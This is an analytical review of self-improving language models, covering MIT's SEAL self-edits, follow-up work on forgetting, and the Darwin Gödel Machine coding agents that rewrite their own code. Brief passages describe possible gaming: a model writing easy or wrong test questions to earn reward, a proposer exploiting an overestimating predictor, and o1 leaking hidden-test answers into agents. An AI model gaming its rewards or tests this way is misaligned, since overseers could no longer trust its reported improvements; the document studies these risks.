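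SEAL's lead over GPT-4.1 looks safer with 200 passages, at 4.4 points, but it may not have lasted. VentureBeat's *Self improving language models are becoming reality with MIT's updated SEAL* (2025) reports that the team expanded the paper later in 2025. SLT Creative's *Self-Adapting Language Models (SEAL)* (2025), a short web summary, lists scores on 200 passages of 58.2% for SEAL and 59.4% for GPT-4.1's material. Its other scores match the June paper, so these two probably come from the revision. The summary is weak evidence, but if its figures are right, both methods now do much better than they did in June, and SEAL is slightly behind.

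The revision also contains tests on models of different sizes. Jyothish Pari told VentureBeat that larger models write more useful self-edits. He said the team had not yet tested whether the skill transfers to entirely new domains or other model architectures, and that SEAL "requires much more testing".

### The wording of the prompt

In one example from Zweiger and colleagues, outer-loop training made the self-edit much longer. To test whether asking for a longer list would give the same benefit, they repeated the single-passage test with four other prompts.

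| What the prompt asks for | Before outer-loop training | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A list of implications | 39.7% | 43.7% | 47.0% |
| A long list of implications | 49.3% | 52.4% | 51.8% |
| A very long list of implications | 45.0% | 51.5% | 52.1% |
| The passage rewritten in a few different ways | 49.4% | 55.3% | 55.6% |
| The passage as questions and answers | 37.3% | 42.8% | 48.7% |

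Adding the word "long" to the prompt raised the score from 39.7% to 49.3% without any outer-loop training. This beat SEAL's headline result of 47.0%, which took two rounds of training with the original prompt. Asking for rewritten passages did as well as asking for a long list.

Length can't be the whole explanation, because a "very long" list did worse than a long one. The outer loop improved results with every prompt. The gains ranged from 2.5 points for the long list to 11.4 for questions and answers, a wider range than the roughly 6 to 11 points that Zweiger and colleagues report for all cases. The best result, 55.6%, came from combining a good prompt with outer-loop training. GPT-4.1's 46.3% comes from the plain list of implications, so a fair comparison with that result would have to let GPT-4.1 rewrite the passages too.

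For the three prompts that started highest, the second round changed the score by less than a point. Pari told VentureBeat that gains after so few steps were exciting because more computing power might bring further improvement. The June results with ReST-EM level off quickly, but more computing power may still help with other methods or larger models, and Pari suggested trying GRPO again.

### The puzzle test

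Zweiger and colleagues also tested whether a model could choose how to train for unfamiliar puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of input and output grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns each input into its output, then apply it to a new grid. They used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has about a billion weights and no special training on ARC.

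A few pairs of grids are very little to train on. Akyürek, Zweiger, Pari and others had already worked on a way around this, called test-time training. Before the model answers, a program makes variants of the examples, for example by rotating, flipping or resizing the grids, and briefly fine-tunes the model on them. In that work, people picked one set of training options for all the puzzles, but in SEAL the model has to pick the options.

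In this test, the model's self-edit is a short form. Four yes-or-no switches determine which kinds of variants the program makes, and a fifth entry determines whether training covers all of the text or only the output. These five settings allow 32 combinations. The model also chooses the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. Functions from the earlier work then produce the variants, so the model writes no training examples itself.

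The outer loop had a single round. The model filled in 15 forms for each of 11 training puzzles, 165 in all, and a form earned a reward of 1 if the updated copy solved the puzzle. The researchers threw out forms that needed more than 375 training steps, to favour solutions that take little compute, and fine-tuned the model on the remaining successful forms. They then had it fill in 5 forms for each of 8 new puzzles.

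Llama solved none of the puzzles when it had examples in its prompt but no fine-tuning. When it filled in the forms without outer-loop training, 8 of 40 attempts (20%) succeeded. After outer-loop training, 29 of 40 (72.5%) succeeded. With the best settings that people had found, it solved every puzzle.

That 100% follows from how the researchers chose the puzzles. Most of ARC is too hard for such a small model, so they kept only puzzles it could solve with the best human-made settings. This makes sense for testing whether the model can learn to choose settings, since impossible puzzles can't test that. But it means 72.5% is not a score on ARC as a whole.

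The 40 attempts also provide less evidence than 40 independent trials would, because the five attempts on each puzzle will often succeed or fail together. With only eight puzzles, each accounts for 12.5 percentage points of the success rate. The improvement is still too large to come from one or two lucky puzzles. SEAL had 21 more successes than the untrained model, and each puzzle can contribute at most five of them, so SEAL must have done better on at least five puzzles.

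It is less clear what the model learned. It may have learned to choose settings to suit each puzzle, or to fill in much the same good form every time. The second would have been enough, since one human-made configuration solved all eight puzzles. Zweiger and colleagues seem to accept this possibility, because they justify the small training set by saying that the model only needs to learn "a fixed self-edit". They could distinguish the two explanations by using the trained model's most common form on every puzzle and seeing whether the score drops.

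### What it costs

A computer can mark a math answer in a fraction of a second, but SEAL takes 30 to 45 seconds to mark a self-edit, because it has to fine-tune a model and then test it. In each round, Zweiger and colleagues test five self-edits for each of 50 passages, three times each, which makes 750 runs. They report that a round took about six hours on two H100s, powerful chips for training AI, so the two rounds took about twelve. That is roughly seven minutes on two chips for every list that the program kept. The puzzle test was smaller, and its outer loop took two to three hours in total on one chip.

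These are small sums for a research laboratory, but the models were also small. Each self-edit would take longer with a larger model, and the program can't save money by reusing old results because the rewards become outdated.

A company offering SEAL to customers would have to pay to run the inner loop again whenever the model was given something new. Pari told VentureBeat that updating weights during use would require "new systems infrastructure". Adam Zweiger, in MIT News, called fully deployed self-adapting models "still far off".

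### Who does what

The model proposes each change within narrow limits. People chose the passages and wrote the instruction, and the results for different prompts show how much depends on that instruction. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* describes the model as filling in a fixed template that people designed. In the knowledge test, people also set the learning rate and other training options, after searching 200 combinations. According to MIT News, the model can choose its data, its learning rate and the number of training iterations, but it never did all of this in the same test. It wrote only the data in the knowledge test, and in the puzzle test it chose the settings while existing functions produced the data.

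Testing is automatic, but crowd workers wrote the questions and reference answers, and GPT-4.1 did the marking. MIT News's phrase "quizzes itself" therefore suggests more independence than the model has. Zweiger and colleagues consider the outside answers an advantage. In some other methods, a model judges its own work or takes a majority vote among its own answers, so it can improve only as far as its judgement allows. But SEAL can train only on passages that come with questions, although Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write those as well.

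A fixed rule accepts or rejects each self-edit. For passages, it keeps the best of five lists, and for puzzles, every form that solved its puzzle within the compute limit. The procedure doesn't have a person read each self-edit before the model trains on it, so people approve the run and not each change. A person could review the self-edits for passages, since they are lists in plain English and there are only 250 in a round. Such a review might be useful, because the rule checks whether the updated copy answers the questions correctly, not whether every statement on the list is true. A list that wrongly said the lighthouse switched to gas in 1903 could still win if none of the questions were about gas. So could a list that damaged the model's knowledge of unrelated subjects. The proof that a Gödel machine needs would have to account for such side effects, at least as far as they affect the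 machine's utility.

People also set the goal, which is to answer the questions or solve the puzzle, and wrote the update rule that turns a self-edit into new weights. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program, including one that collects new data or rewrites the code around the model, but SEAL's self-edits contain only data and settings. SEAL changes the model's weights through a training program that it cannot alter. It does not rewrite any code, although one enthusiast quoted by VentureBeat announced that MIT had built an AI that can "rewrite its own code".

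Still, the outer loop makes the model better at proposing changes to itself, which ordinary fine-tuning does not do. Zweiger and colleagues cite Schmidhuber's 1987 thesis as one forerunner of this idea. But SEAL leaves the prompt, the tests, the rule for keeping self-edits and the update rule as people wrote them, whereas a Gödel machine could replace any part of its program.

The self-edits can come from a different model than the one that learns from them. Zweiger and colleagues suggest a variant in which a separate teacher model writes the material and is rewarded when its student improves. The experiment with GPT-4.1's lists comes close to this, though GPT-4.1 had not been trained to write self-edits. On single passages, its student scored within a point of SEAL.

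## Repeated self-edits and freer choice of the update

A model that learned on the job would have to build each update on the last, which a model in SEAL's training did not do. Zweiger and colleagues tried this with a stream of eight passages. The model wrote one self-edit per passage, the program kept every update, and after each update the researchers repeated the questions about all the earlier passages. Scores on the earlier passages declined gradually, though without "complete collapse". SEAL's training had not rewarded the model for remembering, and the researchers meant the test as a baseline for later work.

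### Why one update overwrites another

Computer scientists call this loss catastrophic forgetting. The weights that help a neural network answer a question about a lighthouse also help it answer questions about other things. Fine-tuning adjusts these weights to suit only the new text, because the old passages are not in the training data.

For a small update, the effect on the old passages is roughly

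$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$$

Here $L_{\text{old}}$ is the model's error on the old passages, $\delta_i$ is the change to weight $i$, and $g_i$ is the rate at which that error grows as weight $i$ increases. If an update raises two weights by 0.01 each, and their rates are 3 and −1, the error grows by 0.02. If the update had left the first weight unchanged, the error would have shrunk by 0.01.

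Zweiger and colleagues suggest several remedies. One is to lower the reward for self-edits that harm earlier knowledge. Another is to allow only changes that preserve the network's responses to old inputs. If $k$ is such an input to a weight matrix $W$, the change $\Delta$ must satisfy $\Delta k = 0$, so that $(W+\Delta)k = Wk$. *HoReN* (2026) notes that AlphaEdit, an existing method of this kind, reduces interference when researchers edit one fact after another.

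### Gates and penalties

A program can also check each update before keeping it. *STABLE* (Hoy and Celik, 2025) adds a gate for this purpose to SEAL's published code. After the program trains an adapter on a self-edit, the gate measures how much the adapter harms earlier knowledge. If the harm exceeds a fixed limit, the program weakens the adapter by multiplying it by a factor between 0.1 and 1, and rejects it if no factor in that range brings the harm within the limit.

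Hoy and Celik ran each version of the gate 12 times, with eight randomly chosen passages per run. The best version allowed accuracy on earlier passages to drop by at most 7 points. With it, the model answered 38.5% of the questions correctly on average after eight edits, up from 33.5% before any editing. Hoy and Celik report a 40% improvement in their conclusion, but that figure is the sum of eight gains averaging about 5 points. With another version, which limited how far the model's word probabilities could move, accuracy fell from 32.0% to 29.5%.

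The experiment had no run without a gate, so it can't show how much forgetting the gates prevented. The results do hint that the gates helped. With a looser budget of 10 points, the model ended up worse than it began on the three oldest passages and better on the five newer ones, as you would expect from forgetting. This pattern didn't appear with the 7-point budget. But the standard errors on these scores are mostly between 5 and 10 points, so the difference could easily be chance.

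In *Self-Consolidating Language Models*, Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used a much longer stream of 100 passages and put the penalty for forgetting into the reward. In their method, SCoL, a frozen SEAL-trained model writes the lists of implications in advance. The model being updated chooses where in its own network to store them, a choice it doesn't have in SEAL. It names up to ten of its 28 layers (the network's successive stages of calculation), and a program trains adapters only in those layers.

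The reward for a choice of layers at passage $t$ is

$$r = A_{\text{new}} - \frac{\lambda}{t-1}\sum_{s=1}^{t-1}\left(b_s - A_s\right)$$

$A_{\text{new}}$ is the accuracy on the new passage, $b_s$ the accuracy on passage $s$ just after the model learned it, and $A_s$ the accuracy on that passage now. With $\lambda = 1$, a choice that reaches 60% on the new passage but lowers accuracy on the old ones by 10 points on average scores 0.5. A choice that reaches 55% without lowering accuracy on the old ones scores 0.55, so it is preferred.

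During training, the model proposes ten choices for each passage. The program tries each on a copy of the model, keeps the best copy and goes on to the next passage. After 50 passages, the outer loop goes back to the model as it was at the start of the stream and trains it to prefer the choices that scored better. The aim is a model that still chooses well after many edits.

| Method | Correct just after each edit | Correct after all 100 edits |
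|---|---|---|
| No editing | 28.2% | 28.2% |
| SEAL's procedure | 13.7% | 1.3% |
| SCoL without the penalty | 34.3% | 14.6% |
| SCoL with the penalty | 35.4% | 20.5% |
| Always the last ten layers | 28.8% | 20.1% |

SEAL's procedure therefore does collapse on a long enough stream of passages. The penalty improves SCoL's final score by about 6 points, but a fixed rule of always updating the last ten layers preserves nearly as much earlier knowledge. Choosing layers for each passage mainly helps the model learn that passage.

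Even in SCoL's best result, the model correctly answers fewer questions about the 100 passages after studying them than it did before it had studied any. Wang and colleagues say that SCoL improves retention over simply prompting the model, but on this test it doesn't.

A more precise remedy uses the formula for $\Delta L_{\text{old}}$ directly. In *Continual Learning via Self-Probe Gradients* (Cho, Chunara and Cha, 2026), the model starts from a few questions it already answers correctly, writes 512 similar ones and records its own answers. A program uses both sets of questions and answers to estimate $g_i$ and scales down each change for which $g_i\delta_i$ is positive. The model never trains on its recorded answers, so a wrong one can slow down learning but cannot teach the model the mistake. When the model learned several tasks in sequence, its average accuracy was 78.9%, compared with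 69.7% for the best alternative. However, people supplied the new training data, so it is not yet known whether the method would work as well with self-edits.

Researchers disagree about how well a model learns a series of tasks when it acts as its own teacher. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) train a model to respond without a demonstration the way it does when shown one. They report that one model learned several skills in turn without getting worse at the earlier ones. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) likewise claims that its method, SDPO, avoids catastrophic forgetting. But *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) found that SDPO changed a model's weights and answers more than GRPO did, which made it learn faster but also made it less stable over a series of tasks. Blending the new weights with the old ones reduced the harm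 with little loss of performance.

### Letting the model decide how to train

SEAL's model writes its training data by following a human-written instruction, such as "produce a list of implications". Alistair Cheong and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University removed that restriction in *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*. They define a self-edit as any "executable update procedure" by which a system tries to make its future version better at a task. Their experiment covers only a small part of this definition, because the model may choose its training data and settings but not the rule that turns them into new weights.

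Before seeing any passages, the model, Qwen3-8B, writes an instruction for turning a passage into training data. It also picks six training settings, including the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. It then receives the passages and follows its instruction. In each round it writes five instructions and follows each one three times for each of 50 passages, which makes 750 self-edits. The outer loop trains it on the two best instructions for each passage and on the data it wrote with them.

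In a second version of the experiment, the model also sees a file with the two best and two worst instructions so far and their scores. The file initially contains instructions from the SEAL experiments. The table gives the share of correct answers to questions on 200 other passages. Most entries have a margin of error of about 3 points.

| Instruction | Before training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
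|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human: list implications | 20.3% | 26.3% | 23.9% | 27.9% | 27.4% |
| Human: rewrite the passage | 50.3% | 46.9% | 45.6% | 43.6% | 40.7% |
| Model's own, without the file | 26.3% | 27.9% | 27.9% | 28.1% | 28.7% |
| Model's own, with the file | 4.4% | 39.5% | 45.1% | 37.7% | 36.5% |

Without the file, the model came up with metaphors ("X is like a gear in a machine"), conditional statements and paradoxes, which did about as well as the weaker human instruction. With the file, it scored 45.1%, tied with the stronger human instruction in the same round but below the 50.3% that this instruction scored before any training.

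People also contributed a good deal to the 45.1% result. The model's best instruction asked for paraphrases in several formats followed by a list of implications. The two best examples in the file, both written by people, asked for rewritten passages and for a long list of implications. The prompt had also advised the model to stay close to the training settings of the best examples. So the model usefully combined two good human ideas, but it didn't discover a better way to learn.

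The 4.4% at the start shows how much damage the model can do when it chooses the update freely. It had asked for hypothetical scenarios and set the learning rate at 0.0015, 50% higher than SEAL's. Cheong and colleagues blame the learning rate, though training on hypothetical events can't have helped the model remember the real ones. Two of its practice instructions had used an even higher rate, 0.005. Those two went into the file as bad examples, and in the next round the model chose a rate of 0.0005.

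Giving the model no instruction also works badly. Cheong and colleagues report from SEAL's published results that a model shown only the passage and left to decide what to write scored 13.8%, compared with 33.5% for training on the passage alone.

More rounds of training didn't lead to better ideas, because the model soon stopped varying them. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity between the five instructions in a round rose from 0.79 to about 0.92 without the file, and from 0.81 to 0.98 with it. Imitating a few winners makes the next batch resemble them. The file made this worse because, after the first round, no new instruction was good or bad enough to enter it, so the model kept seeing the same four examples. Cheong and colleagues suggest rewarding novelty explicitly.

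The steady decline under the "rewrite" instruction is harder to explain, since results with the same instruction improved from 49.4% to 55.6% in SEAL. Cheong and colleagues' rewrites got shorter each round, and they suspect that training favoured brief, safe versions that left facts out. They also removed the original passage from the training data, and keeping it may have helped SEAL's model stay accurate. But they used a different model and grader too, and kept two winners per passage where SEAL kept one, so the cause is uncertain. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) distinguishes catastrophic forgetting, in which new tasks interfere with old ones, from model collapse, in which training on generated data makes models worse. The decline here looks more like collapse, so a remedy for forgetting might not stop it.

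### Letting the model write the test

Most text comes without the questions and answers that SEAL needs for training. Zweiger and colleagues propose that the model draft the questions itself while the passage is in its context. The updated copy would then answer them without the passage.

The model would take over much of the tester's role. It would also set part of the goal, because the questions determine what counts as having learned the passage. If the model wrongly assumes that the lighthouse switched to gas in 1903, it may put the error into both the self-edit and the test, and the copy that repeats the error earns a reward. The model could also earn rewards by writing questions that are too easy. Still, the proposal is more sensible than having the model mark its own answers from memory, since it can take its reference answers straight from the text.

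Several later systems also have models write questions, but to train problem-solving rather than to reward self-edits. In *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025), a person names only a topic, such as algebra word problems. A proposer writes the problems, a solver makes several attempts at each, and the majority answer counts as correct. The proposer earns a reward for problems that are neither too easy nor too hard. A solver that makes the same mistake in most of its attempts is rewarded for it.

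Other designs keep a check outside the model. In *Towards Agentic Self-Learning LLMs in Search Environment* (2025), the question writer looks up facts with a search tool and supplies an answer with each question, and a model that can also use the tool grades the responses. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), one model writes problems, another solves them, and a verifier marks each solution right or wrong. A verifier suits problems with checkable solutions, but it is less clear what could serve as one for a newspaper article.

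In their second experiment, Wang and colleagues reward an update if it makes the new text more probable to the model without making earlier text much less probable. This reward requires no questions. On 40 long documents, SCoL answered 42.3% of the questions correctly, against 32.5% for the unedited model and 38.0% for the same model with the whole document in its prompt. This is encouraging, although 40 documents is a small test. Making a text more probable also doesn't guarantee that the model can use it. For example, in SEAL's knowledge test, training on the passage alone added less than a point.

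### Keeping the changes

None of these experiments lets a model both choose its updates freely and keep them. SCoL keeps its updates but chooses only which layers to update. Cheong and colleagues' model chooses its data and settings, but the program discards the edited copy each time. In both cases people wrote the outer loop and the update rule, and the model can't alter either.

Combining the two would take a lot of compute. SCoL has to try ten copies at every passage, and it can't start on the next passage until it has picked one. The reward formula also requires re-testing each copy on every earlier passage, which adds up to 12,250 re-tests over a stream of 50 passages. Predicting some of the results could reduce the compute needed. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) trains a model to propose improvements to language model development, and replaces most of the full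 training runs with predicted gains, using a small number of real runs to keep the predictions accurate. The model could learn to make proposals whose gains the predictor overestimates.

Ren and colleagues consider changes to weights more stable than changes to agent code. That may be true of updates engineers prepare and test carefully, but it isn't true of SEAL after 100 self-edits. Engineers can restore an earlier copy of the weights, but then they lose everything the model has learned since. An agent that saves what it learns as notes or code can add a new file without altering the old ones.

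## The Darwin Gödel Machine: coding agents that rewrite their own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent that adds features to its own program. Each change produces a new agent and leaves the old one unchanged, and the system keeps both in an archive from which it creates further versions. Zhang, Hu and colleagues presented the system in *Darwin Gödel Machine* in May 2025 and had revised the paper by March 2026. They work at the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute in Canada and the Japanese company Sakana AI.

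A Gödel machine would have to prove that a new feature will help before adding it. Zhang and colleagues think nobody can do this in practice for an agent built on a language model. For example, a seemingly useful tool for running tests may confuse a model trained with different tools. Their system therefore adds the feature first and then measures the result on a benchmark, a fixed set of automatically marked tasks. The "Darwin" in the name refers to evolution, in which variations also arise untested and are selected afterwards.

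### The first agent and its tasks

A run starts with a single agent, a folder of Python code around a frozen model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), which Anthropic released in October 2024. The agent has two tools. One runs commands on a computer, and the other views and edits files, but only whole files, so the model has to rewrite an entire file to correct one line. A short prompt gives the location of the software, the problem to solve and the way to run tests. Zhang and colleagues kept this agent simple so that any improvement would show clearly.

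The main experiment uses SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task begins with a real report of a bug or a missing feature. The agent changes the project's code, and hidden tests then check whether the change works and whether it broke anything else.

Another experiment uses Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Rust. Most of the exercises need a new solution in a single file. Here OpenAI's o3-mini did the exercises, while Claude still wrote the changes to the agent.

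### One round

A run has 80 rounds, and each produces one new agent. A program picks a parent from the archive at random, with some agents more likely to be picked than others. A different model, OpenAI's o1, then looks for something to improve. It receives the parent's code and the record of a task the parent failed, including the attempted fix, the hidden tests and their results.

The prompt requires o1 to propose exactly one improvement that would be useful for any software project, and to write it like a user's feature request. Coding agents routinely work from such requests. The parent agent receives this one as an ordinary task, except that the code to change is its own. The result is a child agent with the new feature.

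Suppose the parent failed because it rewrote a long file to fix one line and accidentally left out a function. o1 might propose an editor that replaces only a short passage. The parent would have to build this with its old editor, but the child could use the new one for its own changes. An agent that gets better at fixing other people's software might therefore also get better at improving itself.

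People help more than the phrase "rewrites its own code" suggests. The researchers put some of their experience into the prompt for o1, which diagnoses the agent's failures. They warn against endless loops and against forcing the model to use a particular tool, and they recommend explicit instructions for unusual tools. *Hyperagents* (2026) points out that people designed this diagnosis step for coding benchmarks and that the agent cannot modify it. Zhang and colleagues used o1 because it reasoned better than the other models available to them, but they see no fundamental reason why an agent couldn't diagnose its own failures.

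Showing o1 the hidden tests is risky because the child will face the same tasks. o1 could include an answer in its proposal, and the parent could write it into the child's code. Zhang and colleagues checked the logs and code changes by hand and found no sign of this. The changes that led to the best agent support this finding, since all are general tools and working methods that would suit almost any Python project.

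The agent also can't edit the program that selects parents, tests children and maintains the archive. Zhang and colleagues didn't allow such edits because searching over these rules might take far more computing power. So the only part of the improvement procedure that can change is how well each parent carries out o1's proposal. As with SEAL, people approve the run but not each change.

### Testing and admission

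Sixty SWE-bench tasks cost about $350 to run with Claude, so the program tests new agents in stages. Each new agent first attempts 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, it gets 50 more. If it then solves over 40% of the 60 and ranks among the two best agents in the archive, it gets another 140. On the Polyglot benchmark, testing ends after the second stage.

A new agent can enter the archive even if it is no better than its parent, because the system doesn't have to use every agent it keeps. The agent only has to run and still be able to edit code, since without that ability it could never change itself again. In the SWE-bench run, 41 of the 80 new agents (51.3%) met this requirement.

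The 200 tasks that Zhang and colleagues list come from only three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified: 153 from Django (a toolkit for building websites), 25 from Sphinx (which produces documentation), and 22 from Astropy (an astronomy package). The reported scores therefore mostly measure repairs to Django, though they may still be close to what the agents would achieve on the whole benchmark.

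### How the program draws a parent

The draw favours agents that score well and have few children. For an agent with score $\alpha_i$ (between 0 and 1) and $n_i$ working children, the weight is

$$w_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-0.5)}}\times\frac{1}{1+n_i}$$

and its chance of becoming the parent is its share of the total weight:

$$p_i = \frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}$$

An agent with a perfect score drops out of the draw, though none came close. Suppose that the archive holds three agents:

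| Agent | Score | Working children | Factor for score | Factor for children | Weight | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0 | 0.047 | 1 | 0.047 | 11% |
| B | 0.5 | 4 | 0.500 | 0.2 | 0.100 | 24% |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | 0.269 | 1 | 0.269 | 65% |

B has the best score but already has four children, so C is the most likely parent. Even A, which solves only a fifth of its tasks, has about a one in nine chance of being chosen, and no agent's chance ever falls to zero. If B had no children, its chance would be 61%.

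The 10 in the formula makes the curve steep, and the 0.5 puts its steepest point at a score of 50%. A rise from 40% to 50% nearly doubles an agent's weight, while a rise from 80% to 90% adds only about 3%. These settings suit agents that score between 20% and 50%. In an archive of much stronger agents, differences in weight would depend almost entirely on the number of children, and the agents couldn't adjust the formula. The formula also counts only working children, so an agent whose children are all broken keeps its full weight and may go on wasting rounds.

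Weaker agents stay in the archive because a change can become useful long after the system makes it. A new feature may lower the score until another feature makes good use of it, or an agent with a valuable feature may score poorly because something else in it is broken. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, created at rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. A system that kept only improvements would have discarded both. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, the company's own account of the project, likewise credits some weaker ancestors with features that led to breakthroughs in their descendants.

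Keeping many agents also lets the system try the same idea more than once. Several agents tried to build a more precise editor. One version had separate modes for whole files, lines and single pieces of text, with a check that could cancel the edit. Agent 24 in the run had a command that replaces a passage only if it occurs exactly once in the file, and this agent became the ancestor of a large group of later agents. A proof searcher or a human planner would have had trouble predicting which design Claude would handle better.

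### What the agents changed

Six code changes turned the first SWE-bench agent into the best one. Two of them let the editor show a chosen range of lines and replace an exact passage instead of a whole file. Another dealt with conversations that grow too long for the model. The first agent failed when this happened, while the new code has the model summarise the older messages and then continues.

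The remaining three changed the agent's workflow. One rejects a solution that is empty or alters only test files, and lets the model try again. The next has the agent collect up to three valid solutions, run the project's existing tests on each and ask a model to choose the best. The last shows the model its earlier solutions and their test results before each new attempt, and asks a model to choose only when the top scores are tied.

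The best Polyglot agent developed similar features. It tries an exercise up to three times, reads the test output in each language's format, and has an editor that can replace passages, insert lines and undo mistakes. It never sees the results of the benchmark's official tests.

Developers had already built agents with precise editors and repeated attempts, and a person could have written any of the six changes in an afternoon. The system's achievement was to identify, without a person choosing among them, which changes help this model.

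Some of the improvement also comes from doing more work on each task. An agent that writes three solutions and tests them all uses more computing power than one that writes only one. Zhang and colleagues confirm that the better agents cost more to run, though some expensive agents did worse than cheaper ones. It would be useful to know how well the first agent would do with three attempts and no other changes.

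### Results and cost

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of its SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0% for the first agent. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) correctly calls this a result on a staged subset. On the 50 Polyglot exercises used during the run, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. Zhang and colleagues then ran the first and best Polyglot agents on the full benchmark, where they scored 14.2% and 30.7%.

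The improvement on Polyglot falls from 24 points on the 50 exercises to 16.5 on the full set. The program chose the winning agent by its score on those 50 exercises, so part of that score probably came from luck or a good fit with them. Luck may also have raised the winning SWE-bench agent's score, although it matters less in a test of 200 tasks.

Zhang and colleagues compared their agent with OpenHands with CodeAct v2.1, the best open-source agent whose results the SWE-bench team had reproduced. People had built OpenHands around the same version of Claude, and it solved 51.0% of the same 200 tasks. The Darwin Gödel Machine therefore brought a deliberately basic agent up to the level of good human-made agent code. That is a success for an automatic method, but it doesn't show that the method can go beyond what people already know how to build. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their agent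 still fell short of the best commercial systems.

One SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Polyglot was much cheaper, at about $5 for 60 exercises with o3-mini.

To find out which parts of the system matter, Zhang and colleagues removed or replaced them one at a time:

| Version of the system | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 exercises) |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, before any changes | 20.0% | 14.0% |
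| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The first agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive: the latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Without an archive, the system hardly improves, because one bad change makes every later change harder and the system cannot return to an earlier version. Keeping an archive but always modifying the best agent in it avoids this problem and recovers most of the lost performance, reaching 39.7% on SWE-bench. Modifying weaker agents as well adds another 10 points.

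The advantage of keeping weaker agents may be smaller than that. SICA, another coding agent that edits its own code, works roughly by always building on its best version. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) lists figures from a later comparison in which the Darwin Gödel Machine scored 53.3% and SICA scored 50.0%. On a set of 60 tasks, a common size in this later work, the difference would be two tasks.

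### Does the improvement speed itself up?

Zhang and colleagues write that the system brings us "one step closer to self-accelerating, self-improving AI systems". They argue that because an agent changes itself by writing code, an agent that writes better code should also make better changes to itself, which should improve it further.

The version in which the first agent writes every change tests this. It uses the same archive, draw and proposals from o1, but later agents never do the modifying, however good they become. It still reached 39.0% on SWE-bench, so 19 of the 30 points of improvement don't depend on agents getting better at changing themselves. Claude could carry out many of o1's proposals well enough with the original two tools.

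The other 11 points are evidence for self-improvement in the stricter sense, and so is the number of new agents that could still edit code, which was 41 of 80 in the full system and 26 of 80 when the first agent wrote every change. Improved agents seem less likely to produce broken ones. This fits the editor example, since an agent that can replace one passage is less likely to ruin the rest of the file.

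Still, the 11-point difference is between two single runs. If each score comes from 200 tasks, the sampling error of the difference alone is about 5 points, and another run might diverge as early as the first round. Zhang and colleagues report repeats only for Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. With 50 exercises, scores of 38%, 42% and 42% would give these figures. All three are well above the fixed modifier's 28.0%, so the Polyglot result looks fairly reliable, although the fixed modifier has only one reported score there.

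The two versions also had unequal budgets. The SWE-bench run with the fixed modifier cost about $10,000, less than half as much as the full system. Part of the difference is because the full system produced 15 more working agents, and testing them at $350 each comes to over $5,000. But a research group with $22,000 to spend could run the fixed modifier twice and keep the better result, or run it for longer. Zhang and colleagues expect little from a longer run, since progress with the fixed modifier was quick in the early rounds and then tapered off.

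Beyond a lasting advantage, acceleration would require improvements to come faster, or cost less, as the agents got better. A direct test would give the first agent and the best agent the same hundred proposals and compare the agents they produce. Zhang and colleagues don't report such a test, and they leave open whether the full system would keep improving after 80 rounds.

Some evidence also counts against the assumption behind the argument. Wang and colleagues, who built the Huxley-Gödel Machine, found that an agent's benchmark score and its potential for self-improvement often don't match. An agent can be good at fixing bugs in Django and still produce disappointing descendants. They therefore rate an agent by how well all its descendants perform. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) accepts this finding. If the score is a poor guide to an agent's ability to improve itself, a rising score doesn't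 imply that self-improvement is speeding up.

The frozen model also limits the Darwin Gödel Machine. When Zhang and colleagues put Anthropic's newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet into the best SWE-bench agent, the agent's score rose from 50.0% to 59.5% without any more self-modification. That gain was almost as large as the 11 points that came from letting improved agents modify themselves, and the Darwin Gödel Machine couldn't have produced the new model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a future version might rewrite its own training program to update the model, but they have not tried this.

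### Other models and other tasks

If the agents had only learned quirks of one model or one benchmark, their code would be of little use elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues checked by moving the best agents to other models and to the other benchmark:

| Best agent from | Tested on | Model | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
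| SWE-bench | Polyglot | o3-mini | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The SWE-bench agent transfers very well. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it scored about 40 percentage points higher than the first agent. The newer model did no better than the older one with the original two tools, but much better with the improved ones. The same agent doubled o3-mini's score on Polyglot, a benchmark not used in its evolution, and came within two points of the agent that evolved on Polyglot. These results are the best evidence that the improvements are general and that o1 did not leak answers from the hidden tests.

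The Polyglot agent, by contrast, doubled o3-mini's score during its own run but raised the score of either version of Claude by only about one point. That gain is too small to support Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that the improvements generalise across models. More likely, the changes made up for weaknesses of o3-mini. Claude 3.5 Sonnet already scored 32.0% with the first agent, slightly more than o3-mini scored with the best one.

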